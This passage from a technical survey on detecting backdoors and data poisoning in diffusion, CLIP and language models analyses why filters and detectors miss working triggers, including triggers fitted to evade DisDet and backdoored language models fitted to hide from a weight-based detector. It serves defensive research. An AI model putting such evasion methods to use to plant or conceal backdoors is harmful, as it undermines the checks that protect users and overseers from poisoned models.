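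The number of poisoned images that remain matters more than the share removed. A filter that catches 90% of the 1,000 poisoned images leaves 100, or about 0.01% of the dataset. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which that proportion was enough to backdoor CLIP. In tests of Nightshade on SDXL, 300 poisoned images corrupted a concept 97% of the time, and 100 did so 85% of the time. This is why the loss filter reduced attack success by less than 5% even though it removed nearly half of the poisoned images, leaving 159 of 300.

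Guo and colleagues found something similar on the Pokemon dataset. Their detector identified about 60% of the poisoned images, but using it without their modified training method reduced the rate of infringing outputs only from 65% to 52%. By contrast, the 57 poisoned images left in Tran and colleagues' worst CIFAR-10 run had almost no effect. Whether a given number of missed images is enough for an attack to succeed therefore depends on the attack.

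Removing only some of the poisoned images can also change the kind of error the model makes. In Pan and colleagues' ImageNette tests, the model mostly generated the wrong object with the mark when the poisoning rate was 5% or more. At lower rates, it usually generated the right object but still added the mark.

The poisoned images that a filter misses may be particularly effective. TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poisoned examples in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP. In a separate test, removing only the detected examples left an attack success rate of 79.0%, while removing all the poisoned examples reduced it to 1.6%. Running the filter again may not find the rest, because poison can be harder to detect when it is rare. Against another attack, BadCLIP++, TraceGuard worked when 20% of the data were poisoned but missed the poison at all four rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tested.

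## When detectors miss triggers that still work

A detector can miss a working trigger for four reasons, each of which calls for a different response. The detection score may not measure what the trigger changes. The attack may not leave the sign that the detector relies on. The defender may have set the threshold using clean samples that differ from those the detector now receives. Or clean and poisoned samples may be so alike that no test can separate them.

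### Scores that discard the difference

Sorting the 3,072 values of a clean 32 × 32 noise array from smallest to largest makes it look like a smooth gradient rather than noise. Sorting doesn't change the histogram, so the PDD score stays the same, and DisDet would pass sorted arrays exactly as often as clean ones. A test that takes position into account, such as one based on the correlation between neighbouring values, would catch them all. That correlation is close to 1 in a sorted array, while in clean noise it averages about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.018.

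The data-processing inequality gives the general rule. Let P and Q be the distributions of clean and poisoned samples, and let T be any calculation on a sample. Then

KL(T(Q) ‖ T(P)) ≤ KL(Q ‖ P).

Computing a score T(x) from a sample x can preserve or reduce the difference between the two distributions, but never increase it. The pre-existing difference is fully preserved only if the likelihood ratio of x can be computed from T(x). Neither a threshold nor a classifier trained on the scores can recover evidence lost in computing them.

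A detector can lose evidence of a trigger at any step. In the earlier Gaussian example, the sum of the values detects the artificial trigger far better than the PDD score does. The histogram keeps nearly all of this evidence, because a defender could estimate the sum almost exactly by multiplying each bin's count by its midpoint and adding the results. DisDet loses the evidence in the next step, when the KL divergence reduces 50 bin shares to one number that measures the size of the gap but not its direction.

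*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example with labelled points in a plane. The detector projects the points onto one direction, adjusts for their labels, and checks whether the results follow the clean distribution. With half of the 150 points poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24, which is no evidence of poisoning, even though the poison changed the decisions of a classifier trained on the data. The poisoned points differ from the clean ones only along the perpendicular direction. With the paper's settings, the two groups are about seven standard deviations apart in that direction, so projecting onto it as well would have exposed the poisoned points.

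A detector for language models lost evidence in a similar way. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a fine-tuned model's weights with the original model's. The method scores every token in the vocabulary at several places in the network and names the token with the highest score anywhere. It failed to name a trigger token in any of eight backdoored models fitted to this statistic, though the backdoors still worked every time. The trigger ranked first in at least one place in each model, but taking the maximum over all the places hid it. Listing the top token from each place would find the trigger in all eight, although Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

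Sui and colleagues tested DisDet on triggers fitted to the PDD score. The table shows the results at the usual threshold of three standard deviations above the clean mean. The ASR figures count only poisoned inputs that pass the detector and produce the target. The ranges cover the DDPM and DDIM samplers.

| Dataset | Noise | PDD score (mean ± standard deviation) | Share that passed | ASR, class target | ASR, one fixed image |
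|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 0.031 ± 0.012 | 99.8% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Fitted trigger | 0.025 ± 0.007 | 99.9% | 80.1–82.0% | 99.9% |
| CelebA | Clean | 0.007 ± 0.003 | 99.8% | – | – |
| CelebA | Fitted trigger | 0.007 ± 0.003 | 99.8% | 85.2–85.9% | 99.8% |

Evading DisDet weakened the attack only slightly. For class targets, the ASR was 7 to 11 percentage points lower than with TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger and no detector. For the fixed-image target, the ASR fell only by the share of inputs that the detector flagged, 0.1–0.2%. The quality of clean images stayed about the same, with FID at most 0.13 worse.

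A stricter threshold made matters worse. At one standard deviation above the clean mean, DisDet flagged 2.5% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 inputs and 16% of the clean ones. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, the AUROC is

Φ((0.025 − 0.031) / √(0.012² + 0.007²)) = Φ(−0.43) = 0.33,

so a poisoned array outscores a clean one only a third of the time. The normal approximation seems reasonable near the middle of the range. It predicts that 80% of the fitted inputs score below the clean mean, and Sui and colleagues measured 80.0%.

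An AUROC below 0.5 means that poisoned inputs tend to score lower than clean ones, so flagging unusually low scores as well as high ones would help a little. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.67. However, the fitted scores are also less spread out than the clean ones, so few of them are extreme in either direction. Under the normal approximation, no rule based on the PDD score alone can flag poisoned inputs more than about 2.1 times as often as clean ones, so at an FPR of 1% it would catch at most about 2.1% of poisoned inputs. On CelebA, the clean and fitted scores have the same reported mean and standard deviation, so reversing the score would gain nothing. Sui and colleagues conclude that future defences should use a different framework.

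The fitted arrays must still be very different from clean noise, because the backdoored model turns nearly every poisoned array into the same picture and clean arrays into ordinary ones. Generating an image is a calculation on the input, so it can't create a difference that the input didn't contain, and some test of the input can therefore separate the two groups. A power-spectrum test or TERD's likelihood test might work, since both depend on the position of each value in the array. Sui and colleagues didn't try either on the fitted triggers.

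A defender can also look for a trigger without knowing it, by comparing queries with one another. The test multiplies two arrays value by value and adds up the products. For two independent clean arrays, the total averages 0 with a standard deviation of 55.4. If both arrays contain the same trigger, with a length of 30 and noise at full strength, the total averages 900, or 16 standard deviations. The service would have to exclude exact repeats, because a user who resubmits saved noise to recreate an image would also produce a very high total.

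A defender needs more queries to detect a fainter trigger. The artificial trigger has a length of only 2.77, but averaging many arrays position by position cancels the noise and leaves the pattern. If the defender averages K clean arrays and multiplies the squared length of the average by K, the result is about 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. A trigger present in every array adds 7.7 per array, so 50 arrays raise the result by 4.9 standard deviations. This test suits the compromised hardware that Sui and colleagues describe, which would add the trigger to all the noise. If only one array in ten contained the trigger, the defender would need about 5,000 arrays for the same increase, and if only one in 10,000 did, about five billion.

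### Attacks that don't leave the expected sign

Every detector described so far assumes something about the attack, and Pichler and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. They treat detection as a hypothesis test in which the defender has to decide whether the training data is clean or partly poisoned, when both are equally likely. The defender may know the clean distribution exactly, but knows only that the poisoned distribution is far from it. If the data can take infinitely many values, for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than chance. Collecting more clean samples doesn't change this. A similar result holds for detectors that judge one sample at a time.

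Digital images can take only finitely many values, but there are so many that this hardly helps the defender. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% on data like CIFAR-10, the defender would need a training set of at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images, even if the clean and poisoned distributions barely overlapped. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the lower bound is about ten samples.

The theorem rules out a guarantee against every possible attack, but Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still work in specific cases. One way around this limit is to learn more about the poisoned distribution, as TERD does by reconstructing the trigger. Another is to reduce the number of possible values, as DisDet does with its 50 bins, but DisDet then misses any attack that doesn't change the share of values in each bin.

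The theorem also allows poisoned distributions of any shape, but a neural network has to be able to learn a real trigger from a limited number of examples. Detectors can therefore do much better than the worst case if their assumptions fit the attack.

The assumptions behind a detector can be quite specific. Guan and colleagues designed UFID to look for outputs that stay similar, so it struggles when BadT2I replaces one object in an otherwise normal scene.

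Elijah relies on a shift in the network's noise estimate that TrojDiff doesn't cause. Mo and colleagues tested it on whole models. With a trained classifier making the final decision, Elijah flagged every TrojDiff model but also every clean one. With thresholds based on clean models alone, it caught 47.5% of the TrojDiff models and wrongly flagged 40% of the clean ones. Elijah's developers had reported far better results, and Mo and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so the size of the failure may depend on the set-up.

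A defender can cover more attacks by combining detectors that rely on different signs, such as UFID's output similarity and NaviT2I's neuron activations. If either detector can raise an alarm, their false alarms add up, so each needs a stricter threshold. If two detectors each perform like the Gaussian example, limiting each to an FPR of 0.5% keeps the combined rate at or below 1% and lowers each TPR from 67% to 58%. The pair then catches about 58% of poisoned inputs from an attack that only one of them can detect. If both can detect the attack and their misses are independent, the pair catches 82%. The misses may well coincide, though, since most prompt detectors detect VillanDiffusion more easily than EvilEdit.

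### Thresholds from unsuitable clean samples

A good detection score still fails if the threshold is set using a clean population that isn't representative. Khilar measured this problem in language models. The threshold was the highest score among a set of clean models from one training recipe, and it seemed to produce no false alarms. But the detector flagged two other clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, because they scored 5% and 6% above the threshold.

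A lower learning rate changes the weights less, so Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before computing the score. False alarms then fell from two to none among the six clean models, and the detector still caught every backdoored model. However, no false alarms in only six models is compatible with a true FPR of up to 39%.

The normal range also varies between kinds of model. In Khilar's experiments, weight changes in clean models ranged in size from 0.96 to 1.05 times the typical value for SmolLM2, the small model used to develop the method. The range was 0.85 to 1.20 for GPT-2 and 0.60 to 1.27 for Qwen2.5. A limit based on SmolLM2 looks precise only because clean versions of that model vary so little.

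DisDet, an input detector for diffusion models, uses a threshold of 0.067 for CIFAR-10 and 0.016 for CelebA. A defender who used the CelebA threshold on CIFAR-10 noise would notice the mismatch immediately, because the detector would flag about 89% of clean inputs.

The opposite mistake, using the CIFAR-10 threshold on CelebA noise, is harder to notice. It would cause practically no false alarms, and DisDet would still catch the Hello Kitty and eyeglasses triggers. On CIFAR-10, TrojDiff's patch appears to raise the average score by about 0.052. A trigger with the same effect on CelebA would average about 0.059, nearly four times the correct threshold but still below the CIFAR-10 one. If its scores varied as much as the Hello Kitty trigger's, DisDet would miss about nine in ten inputs containing it.

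Some thresholds do transfer. Mo and colleagues set TERD's whole-model thresholds on CIFAR-10 and used them unchanged on models trained on larger face images, with no reported errors. TERD averages over the values in the reconstructed trigger, so its score doesn't depend directly on image size.

Strict thresholds are the most sensitive to changes in the clean population. If clean scores follow a standard Gaussian and all rise by half a standard deviation, a threshold set for an FPR of 0.1% now has an FPR of 0.48%, almost five times as high. A threshold set for 10% goes to 22%, about twice as high. If both clean and poisoned scores fall by half a standard deviation, the strict threshold catches 21% of the poisoned inputs in the Gaussian example, down from 37%. The AUROC doesn't change when clean and poisoned scores move together, so it can't be used to detect either the rise in false positives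 or the drop in detections.

The alarm rate gives some warning of these shifts because, when poisoned queries are rare, nearly all alarms are false and the share of queries flagged is close to the FPR. At the intended 0.1%, a service would expect about 100 alarms in 100,000 queries, give or take about 10. The upward shift would produce about 480, and the downward shift about 17. The operator should inspect the flagged queries before changing the threshold, because a burst of triggered queries also raises the count, and recalibrating on them would make the attack look normal.

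Researchers could also test detectors on clean models. Pichler and colleagues note that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models, with no false-positive rate reported for clean ones, even though a model is more likely to be clean. A service that screens queries to every model it hosts would need that rate.

### Clean and poisoned samples that overlap

The last problem has no remedy within a single query. The overlap between two distributions determines the best that any test can do, and *total variation* (TV) measures it:

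TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx,

where p and q are the densities of P and Q. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of samples. A detector flags some set of samples. The clean distribution gives that set a probability equal to the FPR, and the poisoned distribution gives it a probability equal to the TPR. Therefore

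TPR ≤ FPR + TV.

Pichler and colleagues state this limit as a lower bound on the average of the two error rates, which can't be less than ½ − ½TV. The corresponding limit on AUROC follows from taking the highest TPR allowed at every FPR and averaging. That TPR is FPR + TV until it reaches 1, so

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

The table applies both limits to Gaussian noise when the trigger leaves the variance at 1, in which case TV depends only on the trigger's length. The "best possible" columns show what a defender who knew the exact trigger could achieve.

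| Trigger length | TV | AUROC limit | Best possible AUROC | TPR limit at 1% FPR | Best possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 21% | 3% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 39% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 69% | 37% |
| 2.77 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.975 | 84% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 96% | 95% |

The AUROC limit is fairly close to what detectors can achieve, but at a low FPR the TPR limit is often far higher than any detector can reach. The likelihood-ratio test reaches the TPR limit at the threshold where the two likelihoods are equal, and for faint triggers that threshold has a high FPR.

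Overlap also limits the attacker. The model has to respond to the trigger, so the same bound applies to it:

ASR ≤ TV + the share of clean inputs that produce the target.

If TV is 0.3, an attacker can't reach an ASR of 90% unless at least 60% of clean inputs also produce the target, which users would notice. A high ASR therefore implies that the distributions are far apart. If a clean CIFAR-10 model generates horses 10% of the time, DisDet's fitted triggers, with an ASR of at least 80% for horses, need a TV of at least 0.7. When the target is the fixed image, TV has to be close to 1. The PDD score missed those triggers because it discarded the difference between the distributions, not because the inputs overlapped.

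Mo and colleagues tested TERD on weakened triggers by multiplying the original trigger by a factor between 0 and 1. Detection got worse when the factor was very low, such as 0.1 for TrojDiff. At those factors, images generated from clean inputs were also severely damaged, which Mo and colleagues argue a person could spot without TERD. They attribute both effects to heavy overlap between clean and poisoned noise.

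The arithmetic fits this explanation for BadDiffusion. Multiplying a trigger of length 30 by 0.1 reduces its length to 3, and even a perfect copy of the trigger would give an error rate of 6.7% on both classes. The explanation fits TrojDiff less well, because Mo and colleagues describe scaling only the trigger, not the noise mixed with it. If the noise kept its usual strength of 0.6 across the whole array, the average squared value would be about 0.36 instead of 1, and the two distributions would hardly overlap. In that case, the poor results may come from a failed reconstruction.

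Sui and colleagues also tested DisDet on weaker versions of TrojDiff. They set the threshold at the clean mean, which flags roughly half of all clean noise. Even so, 76.6% of inputs with the weakest trigger passed. Inputs that both passed and produced the target made up 36.5% of the total, so the trigger worked on 48% of those that passed. With the second-weakest trigger, 59.3% of inputs passed, and the trigger worked on 82% of those. The weakest trigger had lost much of its effect, as one would expect when poisoned noise overlaps with clean noise.

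But overlap doesn't explain why DisDet missed so many. The weakest version appears to be a blend of 95% noise and 5% picture, which has an average squared value of at most about 0.905, 3.7 standard deviations below the clean average. Testing this value alone would catch at least three quarters of the inputs at an FPR of 0.1%, a far stricter setting than DisDet's.

The same trade-off between stealth and success has appeared with other detectors. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for language models that measures how often the main model accepts text proposed by a smaller draft model. A trigger normally lowers this acceptance rate. One backdoored model, fitted to keep the rate up, had an acceptance rate of 0.618 on triggered prompts, close to the clean average of 0.657, but its ASR was only 1%. *Backdoor Sentinel* reports that its noise-consistency test still worked satisfactorily against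 a model trained to suppress the signal it measures. However, the backdoors in Khilar's eight fitted models worked every time, which shows that suppressing one score need not weaken the attack.

If the distributions really do overlap, the defender's only option is to test several queries from the same source together. Pichler and colleagues show that the TV between groups of N samples is at most N times the TV between single samples, and this bound is smaller if only some of the samples in a group are poisoned. With a TV of 0.01 for one query, the TPR at 1% FPR can't exceed 2%. Reaching a TPR of 50% at the same FPR would take at least 49 queries, all with the trigger. For a Gaussian shift, it would take about 8,600, even if the defender knew the trigger. But a trigger that faint can raise the chance of generating the attacker's image by at most one percentage point per query.
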